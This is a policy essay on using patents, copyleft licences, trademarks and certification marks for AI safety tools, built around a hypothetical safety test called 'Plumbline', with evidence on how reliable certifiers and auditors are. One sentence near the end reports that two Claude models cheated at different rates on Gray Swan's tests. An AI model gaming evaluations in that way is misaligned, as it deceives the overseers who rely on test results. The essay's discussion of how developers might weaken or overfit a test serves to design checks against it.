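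*Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, the working-paper version, covers drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis. It allows for the fact that the pool may have selected drugs or countries where licensing would have grown anyway, and reaches the same conclusion. Sales lagged behind licensing because the pool bundles many countries into each licence. If a manufacturer accepts a licence for 100 countries but intends to sell in only ten, the data show 100 newly licensed markets and ten new sources of supply.

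*Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) studied the same pool using licensing contracts, public drug purchases, clinical trials and drug approvals. Wang's summary for general readers in The Conversation, *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, concludes that the pool widened access to generic HIV drugs in developing countries without weakening the incentive to innovate. Companies outside the pool also explored new uses for its drugs, such as different combinations.

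Generic manufacturers already wanted to sell these drugs and had the factories to make them, so a patent licence removed a real obstacle. Users of the Eco-Patent Commons had to find a useful patent among 94 inventions and work out how to apply it without help. Sharing AI safety patents would be more like licensing the medicines if owners also released working code and developers already wanted the tool. The gap between licences and sales is also a reason not to judge SAIL by how many members or patents it has.

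### Licences that require safety measures

Patent owners and programmers can also use their rights to require safer behaviour in return for access. The best-known precedent is the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source software licence. Anyone may use and change GPL code, but a company that distributes a program containing it must release the whole program on the same terms. The condition therefore passes to every later version, an arrangement known as copyleft or share-alike.

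In an online essay, Vendrov and Kozak proposed a similar licence for AI safety. Developers who built on the licensed code or model would have to follow certain safety practices, such as being audited by an AI safety organisation, and require the same of anyone who used the result. A committee of respected experts could decide whether someone had broken the terms, possibly with the help of an automated alignment benchmark. Since many important safety measures don't exist yet, the licence might also require everyone to follow its latest version.

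Cason Schmit and two co-authors proposed a related scheme, CAITE ("Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement"), in the journal *Science* in 2023. Developers would release models and training data under a copyleft licence with ethical conditions, and would assign their enforcement rights to one trusted organisation, which could sue violators on behalf of them all. The idea borrows from "patent trolls", firms that collect patents and sue companies that use them, but the aim is to enforce ethical rules. A single enforcer would also help because an individual researcher can rarely afford to sue a large company.

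One commenter on Vendrov and Kozak's essay objected that large companies go to great lengths to avoid GPL software, often by writing their own closed versions, and would do the same to avoid the proposed safety conditions. Vendrov and Kozak argue that the GPL threatens a company's business because it stops the company from keeping its software proprietary, whereas most of the safety conditions would impose only a small overhead and let the company keep all its profits. But they accept that companies might fear a clause that let an outside body rewrite the terms later.

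Their reply is convincing for light conditions, such as publishing test results, but less so for an expensive audit. Suppose 60 developers would install a free filter under the MIT licence, and each installation would prevent 10 harmful incidents a year, for a total of 600. If the licence also required an audit, each developer who accepted would prevent 15 incidents a year. At least 40 developers would have to accept to prevent as many incidents as before. If only 30 did, the total would fall to 450. The developers who refuse are also likely to be the least careful, for whom both the filter and the audit would have done the most good.

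Vague conditions would put off even willing companies. Another reader of the essay doubted that anyone could turn broad safety principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to apply. A requirement to run a named test before release is easier to check than a duty to be "beneficial", but it can become outdated or easy to game.

A company can easily refuse a licence's conditions if it can write its own substitute. Copyright in Breakwater's code would not stop a competitor from reading Alder's paper and building the same filter without accepting any conditions. Alder could prohibit this with a patent, but like other patent owners, it would have trouble detecting what competitors do on private computers. Conditions should be harder to avoid for things that are expensive to recreate, such as a large trained model or a dataset that took thousands of hours of human work.

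## Could a trademark protect a shared safety tool and leave its code free?

The owner of a safety tool can attach conditions to its name rather than its code. Suppose Alder also writes a safety test called Plumbline, which sends a chatbot 500 dangerous requests and counts the harmful answers. Alder releases the test under Apache 2.0, so anyone may copy, change and sell the code. But it registers the name as a trademark and lets others use the name only for versions that score chatbots the same way as the original, or for results that somebody has checked.

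Permission to use code doesn't normally include permission to use its name. Apache 2.0 doesn't allow use of the owner's trademarks except in customary statements about where the software came from, and the MIT licence doesn't mention trademarks.

### What control of the name can achieve

The main threat is that someone weakens the test and keeps its name. Suppose a chatbot passes Plumbline if it gives harmful answers to at most 3% of the requests, or 15 of the 500. Birch's chatbot gives 50 harmful answers, a rate of 10%, and 40 of them are to the 50 hardest requests. If Birch deletes those requests, its chatbot gives 10 harmful answers to the remaining 450, a rate of 2.2%, and passes. Apache 2.0 allows Birch to make this change, but the trademark lets Alder stop Birch from advertising the result as a pass on Plumbline.

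Birch can still rename its version Gauge and announce that its chatbot passed Gauge. Only buyers who know Plumbline might ask why Birch used a different test. A trademark therefore does little for a safety tool until the tool has a reputation.

A trademark also brings in little money for research. Alder could charge for the name, but a developer who found the fee too high could keep using the code under another name. This helps the tool spread, but Alder can't recover its costs as a patent owner might. A trademark doesn't make anyone run the test, either. A developer could even use the weakened version privately and release a chatbot based on the results, without mentioning Plumbline in public.

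### Where trademark law stops

Trademark law does not protect the features that make a product work. Marketing Displays had patents on a pair of springs that kept temporary road signs upright in the wind. After the patents expired, a competitor copied the springs, and Marketing Displays argued that buyers recognised its signs by them. In *TrafFix Devices v. Marketing Displays* (2001), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument because the springs were functional, and it treated the expired patents as strong evidence that they were. Alder couldn't use a trademark to control Plumbline's scoring method either, even if every safety engineer associated the method with Alder.

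Sometimes a name becomes part of how software works. One version of Sega's game console ran only games whose code contained the letters SEGA, and then displayed a message that Sega had produced or licensed the game. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to let Sega use that message to block a competitor's compatible games. If other programs have to call Plumbline with the command "plumbline", a renamed version could probably keep that command.

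A trademark can't replace an expired copyright or patent. Twentieth Century Fox did not renew the copyright in a television series, and a company called Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold the videos as its own. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that trademark law did not require Dastar to credit the original makers, because Dastar was the producer of the videos it sold. Alder would have similar trouble using trademark law to demand credit for ideas that Birch took from Plumbline. Apache 2.0 does require Birch to keep Alder's copyright notices in any code it copies, but that duty comes from copyright.

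An owner can also lose a trademark by letting others use it without controlling the quality of what they offer under it. The Freecycle Network, a non-profit, let local groups use its name for giving away unwanted items. It had no contractual right to control how the group in Sunnyvale, California, used the name, and it supervised the group very little. In *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the network had abandoned its trademarks through this practice, known as "naked licensing". An open-source project that invites everybody to use its name on any version takes the same risk.

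Finally, an owner cannot stop people from referring truthfully to its product. The pop group New Kids on the Block sued two newspapers for using its name in paid telephone polls about the group. The Ninth Circuit sided with the newspapers in 1992. It allowed people to use a trademark this way if there is no easy way to identify the product without it, they use no more of it than necessary, and nothing suggests that the owner has endorsed them. Lawyers call this nominative fair use, and other US courts apply somewhat different versions of the test. A researcher who writes that a chatbot gave 50 harmful answers on Plumbline doesn't need Alder's permission to use the name.

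### What the owner of a certification mark must do

Alder could register a certification mark for chatbots that pass. The U.S. Code allows an organisation without any business of its own to own such a mark, as long as it exercises legitimate control over how others use it. In return, the owner accepts duties that ordinary trademark owners don't have. Under the U.S. Code, the government can cancel a certification mark at any time if the owner

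- fails to control its use,
- makes or markets goods that carry it,
- lets people use it for anything other than certifying, or
- discriminates by refusing to certify goods that meet the standard.

The owner of a certification mark may not sell the goods it certifies. The law firm Finnegan says this rule is meant to keep the standard objective, because an owner that sold such goods would be setting the standard for its own products.

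Alder could not put its own certification mark on the chatbot it sells, however well it scored. Alder would also have to certify Birch's chatbot if it passed, even if Birch were Alder's closest competitor. An ordinary trademark would avoid both restrictions. Alder could publish its own scores under the Plumbline name and choose which competitors to license, but those competitors would have little reason to trust the test or submit to it.

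Alder could instead give the mark to an organisation that doesn't build models. For example, Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri, could register a certification mark for models it has tested with Petri. Meridian could then certify Claude and competing models on equal terms, which Anthropic could not do.

The duty to certify everyone who qualifies does not always work. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, describes how Alaska's Division of Agriculture refused to let cannabis carry the "Alaska Grown" mark because it feared losing federal funds, although the plants were grown, harvested and sold in the state. Cancelling the mark would not have helped the growers, because they wanted to use it. If a test's owner treats a developer unfairly, the developer could face the same problem, so the owner's appeals process matters a great deal.

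### Certified Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that companies use to run programs across many servers. Dozens of suppliers could change it in ways that stopped a customer's programs from working after a switch to another supplier. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, owns the name, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) manages a conformance programme for Kubernetes. A supplier that passes may display the Certified Kubernetes logo and use a combined name such as "XYZ Kubernetes". Suppliers can still sell versions that fail under a different name.

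According to CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance*, suppliers run the tests themselves with a program called Sonobuoy, submit the results to a public repository and wait for a reviewer to approve them. Self-testing is cheap but makes cheating easier, so the programme's terms require suppliers to let their customers run the same tests. If a customer's results show that the product fails and the Linux Foundation notifies the supplier, the supplier has 30 days to pass again or lose the right to use the name. Public results and customer testing replace much of the inspection that would otherwise be needed.

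Kubernetes (2017) announced that the requirements would change with each version of the software. A supplier can newly certify a product for the current version or either of the two before it. Permission to use the name then lasts until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's release, whichever is later. If one version came out on 1 January and the next on 1 May, permission for the older version would last until 1 February of the following year. A supplier that keeps certifying later versions can keep using the name for the older one too. When permission runs out, the supplier must remove the name from its marketing within 30 days.

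The CNCF terms also bar suppliers from claiming that CNCF certified their product, since suppliers run the tests themselves, or that one product is "more certified" than another. CNCF members and non-profits take part for free. Either side can end a supplier's participation by written notice, and the terms provide no independent appeal. The owner of a registered certification mark would have to be more careful, because removing a supplier that still met the standard could count as discrimination.

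The Kubernetes programme shows that an owner can keep a name meaningful while leaving the code free. This is easier for compatibility than for safety, because a Kubernetes test can check whether a command produces the expected result, while a safety test involves judging answers that people may disagree about.

### How MLCommons controls benchmark results

MLCommons uses trademarks to control statements about test results. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Under the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may publish a score that MLCommons hasn't reviewed, but it must put the word "unverified" next to the score and add the statement "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review.

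Every published score must name the benchmark, its version and the system the company tested. Companies may compare scores from different versions only if MLCommons lists those versions as compatible, and may not compare an MLPerf score with a score from a different benchmark. Anyone can report a violation. If MLCommons confirms it, the company has three business days to take the statement down. MLCommons can also publicly criticise the company, refuse its future submissions or, if the violations continue, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

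The rules for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, are stricter. The benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts in each language, and developers can use practice versions to prepare for the official test. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results, even if they are labelled unofficial. Developers may share them only inside their own organisation.

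This ban stops a company from repeating the practice test until it gets a good grade and then advertising that grade, but it would also stop an independent researcher from publishing a bad grade. Trademark law alone probably doesn't allow MLCommons to enforce the ban against a researcher who truthfully reports an unofficial result, because such a report looks like nominative fair use. MLCommons would have a stronger case if the researcher had agreed to the ban to get the test.

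SPEC, an organisation that has long published computer speed benchmarks, also applies its naming rules to journalists. A journalist who hasn't signed a contract with SPEC can probably ignore the rules as long as the article is accurate and doesn't suggest that SPEC endorses it. For a safety test, the "unverified" label seems better than a ban, since it warns readers without silencing the people most likely to find problems.

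### The Model Context Protocol's move to a foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to data and other software. Anthropic made it open source in November 2024 and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. The fund's leading members included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all compete with Anthropic in some way (Linux Foundation, 2025).

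MCP spread rapidly while Anthropic still controlled it, so neutral ownership can't explain its early spread. By the time ownership changed, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that connect a model to a particular tool or data source. Amazon Web Services and Google both welcomed the change. Neutral ownership may matter more for keeping competitors using the standard once they have built products around it.

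The announcement describes the fund as a neutral home for the code but does not cover the terms for using the MCP name. A company could donate a tool's code but keep the rights to the tool's name, and would then still decide who could advertise a compatible product.

### WordPress and WP Engine

WordPress, the open-source software behind many websites, shows what can happen when the people who control a name also compete with those who use it. The non-profit WordPress Foundation owns the trademark, and Automattic, a company led by WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg, holds the commercial rights to it. Automattic sells website hosting, and so does WP Engine, which has hosted WordPress sites since 2010.

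In September 2024, Mullenweg publicly attacked WP Engine for contributing too little to WordPress. He demanded 8% of its monthly gross revenue for the use of the WordPress brand, according to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*. WP Engine's own timeline, *Ensuring Stability and Security*, records what followed. On 25 September, WordPress.org, which distributes updates and add-ons, blocked WP Engine, so WP Engine's customers had to update their add-ons by hand or find another way. A week later, WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg. On 12 October, WordPress.org took over the listing of a popular add-on that WP Engine had developed.

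The dispute also divided the people who worked on WordPress. Automattic offered severance pay to employees who wanted to leave, and 159 people, 8.4% of its staff, accepted. WordPress.org added a checkbox to its login page that required users to denounce WP Engine to log in. In December 2024 a federal judge ordered Automattic to remove the checkbox and to stop "blocking, disabling, or interfering with" WP Engine's access to the site, 404 Media reported.

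Automattic and WP Engine disagree about how WP Engine may use the trademark. In *Defending Open Source* (2025), Automattic concedes that WP Engine's early use was "largely nominative" but accuses it of deceptive branding under its later private-equity owners. Automattic sued on that basis in October 2025. WP Engine replies that it refers to the software as the rest of the industry does, and that this is fair use.

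The court has mostly dealt with other issues. According to Search Engine Journal, it dismissed WP Engine's separate claim of trademark misuse in September 2025 because misuse is only a defence against an infringement claim. Courthouse News reported that the judge let several other claims proceed, including defamation, and dismissed some of the antitrust claims but allowed WP Engine to rewrite them. *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) reports that a year later Automattic failed to get the antitrust claims dismissed, although it won on seven points. *Judge Says He’s Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine’s Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge was leaning against punishing Automattic for allegedly letting messages disappear. Two years after the lawsuit began, it had not reached trial.

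WP Engine kept its right to use the WordPress code throughout the dispute. The immediate harm came from losing access to WordPress.org, which a trademark owner doesn't need to control. A safety tool's owner could avoid much of this trouble by publishing its fees and naming rules before anyone depends on the tool, and by letting other organisations distribute copies of the code. It would also help if the owner didn't compete with the companies that use the name.

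### A design for Plumbline

Alder would transfer the Plumbline name to a non-profit trust that builds no chatbots. The trust would own an ordinary trademark, "Plumbline", for the software, and a certification mark, "Plumbline Pass", for chatbots that meet the 3% limit. It would need both because it distributes the software itself, and the owner of a certification mark generally can't supply goods that carry it. The trust therefore couldn't use a certification mark for approved versions of the software. Developers could advise on new questions but would not decide individual cases.

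A modified version of the software could keep the name if it passed a two-part conformance test. First, it would have to send exactly the same requests as the original, which the trust could check with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Second, it would have to score 2,000 stored chatbot answers and agree with the official scores on at least 98% of them.

The 98% rule would not be enough by itself. It allows 40 disagreements, so if 400 of the stored answers are harmful, a weakened scorer could mark 40 of them, or 10%, as safe and still conform. The trust should therefore allow a scorer to mark no more than ten of the harmful answers, or 2.5%, as safe. It should also keep some stored answers private, in case a programmer tunes a scorer to the public ones.

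The whole number in Plumbline's version number would go up whenever a change affected scores, and the decimal would go up for other repairs. Developers could compare a score on Plumbline 2.0 with one on 2.1, but not with one on 3.0. A pass would apply only to the version of the chatbot that the trust had reviewed, and would last 12 months. Alder would have to test its chatbot again after any update that could change its answers.

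**Permitted wording.** The trust would publish examples, as MLCommons does.

| Statement | Does the speaker need the trust's approval? |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot 4.2 has a Plumbline Pass (version 2.1, March 2027)" | Yes, after a review |
| "Our chatbot 4.2 gave 11 harmful answers on Plumbline 2.1 (unverified)" | No, if it is true |
| "Gauge is based on Plumbline 2.1, with 50 requests removed" | No, if it is true |
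| "Try our new test, Plumbline Pro" | Yes |
| "Plumbline proves that our chatbot is safe" | The trust would never approve this |

Running the software would be free, but the trust could charge for reviews. If a review took 20 hours at $150 an hour, every developer could be charged $3,000, whether or not the chatbot passed. Forty reviews would bring in $120,000, all of which would pay for reviewers' time, so the trust would need grants to write new questions and take violators to court. If the trust instead charged 8% of revenue, as Mullenweg demanded, a developer with annual revenue of $100 million would owe $8 million a year, and few would pay that to use a name.

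MLCommons can send an unresolved dispute to a vote of the working group that runs the benchmark, whose members may compete with the accused company. Plumbline's appeals would go to three people with no ties to any chatbot developer, who would publish their reasons within 30 days. US law requires a certification mark's owner to treat developers equally, and published reasons would help the trust show that it does.

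**Withdrawal.** A developer whose chatbot no longer passed would have 30 days to fix it, as in the Kubernetes programme. A developer that made a false statement would have three business days to remove it. The trust should not withdraw a pass after one failed run, because a chatbot's answers vary. A chatbot with an independent 2.2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request would average 11 harmful answers per run, but in about 9% of runs it would give more than 15 and fail. Repeating the run several times would show whether the chatbot had become worse.

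### Three ways to misuse or change the test

Suppose a university makes Plumbline run twice as fast without changing the requests or the scores. It can release the faster version under a new name immediately. To use the name Plumbline, the university must run the free conformance test, publish the results and wait for the trust to accept them. The delay is a minor burden, but a slow or unfriendly trust could make it a serious one. If the university translates the requests into Portuguese, the fingerprint check will fail even if the translation is excellent. The trust would need a separate set of requests and stored answers for each language. Until those existed, the university could only describe its test as a translation of Plumbline.

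Birch's weakened version, which omits the 50 hardest requests, would fail the fingerprint check. If Birch kept every request but made the scorer more lenient, the stored answers would probably expose the change. The trust could then order Birch to stop using the name, and sue if it refused. But if Birch calls its version Gauge and is open about what it removed, the trust can only explain publicly why the two tests differ. The trust would also miss a version that Birch used privately, unless Birch made a public claim about the result.

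The last case is a developer that advertises a Plumbline Pass it never earned. Anyone could check that the chatbot wasn't on the trust's public list. The developer might reply that the chatbot had passed in private, so the trust would ask for its records and run the test again. A chatbot that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would almost never give 15 or fewer in 500 by luck. The trust could then demand a correction and, if necessary, go to court.

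A more careful developer could avoid the name and advertise that its chatbot had "passed leading safety tests", which would not infringe the trademark. A regulator or competitor might be able to challenge the statement as false advertising, but would first have to find out which tests the developer meant.

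## Do certification marks make safety claims more reliable?

Plumbline's trust could control every use of its name and still certify unsafe chatbots. A mark helps buyers only if safe products are more likely to carry it than unsafe ones. If a certifier passes 90% of safe chatbots and 90% of unsafe ones, buyers learn nothing from the mark about whether a chatbot is safe.

To check whether a mark meets this condition, someone has to measure safety without relying on the certifier. Researchers and government investigators have done this for a few marks outside AI.

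### The TRUSTe seal

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million popular websites. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software signed up to each site with a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware, which secretly monitors users.

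Edelman did the same for a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site. It was smaller but still present among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

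Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, where the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious one can use it to look respectable. Suppose untrustworthy sites are four times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones. Even if the certifier accepts every trustworthy applicant, it must reject more than three quarters of the untrustworthy ones before a site with the seal is more likely to be trustworthy than a site without it.

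TRUSTe did little to remove bad sites once it had certified them. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a site to change anything. It would also have lost a paying customer with each revocation.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. The failure rate doesn't answer Edelman, because it doesn't show which applicants failed. The required changes are a stronger argument, because certification may have improved each site even though the sites that applied were worse than average. A comparison at a single point in time can't rule that out.

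Part of the problem was that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies but did not limit how many emails a site sent or what its downloads contained. A single address entered at Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe could therefore apply its rules correctly and still mislead visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An AI safety mark could mislead buyers in the same way if it covered only data protection.

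TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. The trend is consistent with the idea that website visitors learned slowly and kept trusting the seal because respectable companies had displayed it first.

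BBBOnLine investigated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its result is uncertain because it covers only 287 sites. About seven of them would have been untrustworthy at the general rate, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate suggested that those with the seal were less trustworthy, but this wasn't statistically significant either. Stricter checks may have avoided TRUSTe's problem, but there is little proof that the seal identified better sites. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

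### Fake products with an Energy Star

Energy Star is the US government's mark for products that use little energy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a dishonest company could get it. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators set up four fake companies and applied to use the mark on 20 products, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010).

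The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that Energy Star approved 15 of GAO's 20 phony products, rejected two and didn't respond about the other three. One of the approved products was a gas-powered alarm clock. Real companies asked to buy two of the products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) attributes the approvals mainly to the programme's failure to verify the energy savings that manufacturers reported.

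This test checked whether a dishonest applicant could get the mark, and did not measure how many real products carried it wrongly. Unlike the fake companies, an established manufacturer has a reputation to lose and competitors who may test its products. But the result shows that a mark is weak evidence when the certifier accepts the applicant's own figures.

Energy Star then began to require third-party certification. In 2011 some manufacturers told GAO that testing costs might lead them to reduce their participation. A safety mark could have the same problem. If thorough testing costs too much, small developers with safe products may go without the mark, and buyers may wrongly take its absence as a warning.

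### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor can remove the need to trust the applicant's figures, but not if the auditor wants to please the applicant. Suppose an auditor earns $3,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for another four years if the report is favourable. An honest report that loses the client would cost the auditor $12,000 in fees.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to change this incentive. Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest to choose and pay their own auditors as before.

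Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned unannounced to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers had some measurements repeated at the other plants too, so that they could check the accuracy of the readings in both groups.

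Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

This is the strongest evidence on how to make a mark reliable, because the plants in the two groups differed only by chance before the trial began. But Duflo and colleagues changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so we can't tell from their main comparison how much each change contributed. An auditor with no client to please might still invent readings to save work if nobody repeated the measurements. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, which gave them a reason to clean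 up, whereas a developer that loses a voluntary safety mark may lose only some sales.

### eBay's badge for good sellers

Some marks help buyers. eBay gives a "top rated seller" badge to sellers with enough sales and few complaints from buyers. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) compares near-identical listings on eBay's British site that differed in whether the seller held the badge at the time. The badge increased demand, and the effect was larger in crowded markets, in categories where few other sellers had the badge, and for sellers with short track records.

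The study measured what buyers chose, not how satisfied they were afterwards, so the badge improved their choices only if it is a good guide to service. That is plausible, because eBay awards the badge based on past transactions, and sellers cannot earn it with a written statement. eBay also takes a share of each sale, so it loses money if the badge sends buyers to sellers who disappoint them. TRUSTe, by contrast, earned its fee whether or not a certified site behaved well.

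AI safety is harder to certify from past results than an eBay seller's service is. A buyer notices when a parcel is late and can complain, but a company may never find out that its chatbot helped a customer plan a crime. The worst failures may also be so rare that a dangerous system has a clean record until the first one happens. A mark for AI therefore depends more on tests and inspections done before anything goes wrong.

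### What AI certificates cover

By late 2026 companies could choose between several certificates for AI. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own procedures, but doesn't have to test any model. A company could therefore meet the standard and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous answers.

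IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme run by an international association of engineers, certifies particular AI systems, so its assessments are closer to what a buyer will use. An assessor compares evidence about each system with criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. But a well-documented system can still fail under an attack that the documents don't mention.

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its owner, AIUC, also offers insurance for agents. Certification includes technical tests of the agent. In May 2026, for example, Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for accounting firms, announced that its agents had earned the certificate. The audit firm Schellman had assessed how well they protected data, stayed within their limits, resisted attacks and avoided errors. Some other requirements, including some on safety and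 effects on society, depend more on judgement, and a company can meet them with documents alone.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Who pays | Does the assessor test the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures | A certification firm | The company | Not required |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Evidence about one AI system | An assessor authorised by IEEE | The company | Mainly a review of evidence |
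| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | An audit firm authorised for the scheme | The company | Yes, for some requirements |

In all three schemes, the company that wants the certificate pays for the assessment, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Accreditation provides some supervision of the assessors. The audit firm Sensiba notes that ANAB, a US body that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. AIUC-1's auditors need accreditation too. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but competent firms still want to keep their clients. Finding out whether AI auditors give in to that pressure would take something like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

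How long a certificate lasts also matters. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is normally valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. A developer that released a new model every two months would release 18 in that time. This matters less if the certificate covers procedures, which change slowly, but buyers may not notice that it doesn't cover individual models. A certificate for Anthropic's procedures couldn't help a buyer choose between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, although the two cheated at very different rates in Gray Swan's tests.

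AIUC-1 requires new technical tests every quarter, and its owner updates the standard just as often. This helps, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest test results. If a company builds its agent on another developer's model, that developer can also change the agent's behaviour between tests by updating the model. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most advanced systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even updated tests can therefore still miss new kinds of failure.

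### The White House timetable for auditors

The largest American developers have also promised to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

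The accord didn't set any dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
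| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The accord calls for independence but, as Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't settle what independence requires, who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

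The order of the deadlines adds to the problem, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. The company also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer met a very low standard. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish the findings. Companies also hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

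The accord doesn't create a mark, but a company could advertise that an independent auditor had checked its models. Readers couldn't compare that claim with a competitor's. Careful auditors also have reason to want common rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

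### Why use marks at all?

The alternative to an imperfect mark is often no outside check. A hospital that buys a chatbot can't easily test it for rare failures, and it makes little sense for every hospital to try. If 50 hospitals each spent 40 hours on tests, they would use 2,000 hours in total. A single 200-hour audit could be more thorough, and the hospitals would only need to read the report.

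Marks may be especially useful to new developers. The eBay badge helped sellers with short track records most, and a small AI company with a safe product has a similar need to prove itself to strangers. Preparing for an audit can also lead a company to fix problems it would otherwise ignore, as TRUSTe said of its applicants. An imperfect mark can still provide both benefits, but they would shrink if buyers learned that unsafe products could easily get the mark.

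### Designing a more reliable mark

Random assignment and central payment have the best evidence behind them, as long as someone also repeats some of the audits. Plumbline's trust could adopt all three cheaply. It could pay reviewers from its $3,000 fee and choose a reviewer at random for each case. If a second reviewer repeated one review in five, 40 reviews would require eight more, and the fee would rise to $3,600. If a reviewer wrongly passed five chatbots, the trust would then have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

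The same system would be harder to run for the most advanced models. Few organisations have the skill to test them, and developers may refuse to give secret information to an auditor they didn't choose. The six companies that signed the accord could pay into a shared fund and agree on a list of qualified auditors, and an outside body would draw from it. With only three or four names on the list, an auditor would soon be assigned the same client again, so the protection would be weaker than in Gujarat.

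There is less direct evidence for hidden test questions, which Gray Swan already uses. Suppose Plumbline published 400 of its 500 requests and kept 100 secret. A chatbot that gives harmful answers 10% of the time might, after training on the public requests, do so on only 1% of those. It would then give about four harmful answers to the public requests and ten to the secret ones. That is 14 in total, or 2.8%, so it would pass under the 3% limit.

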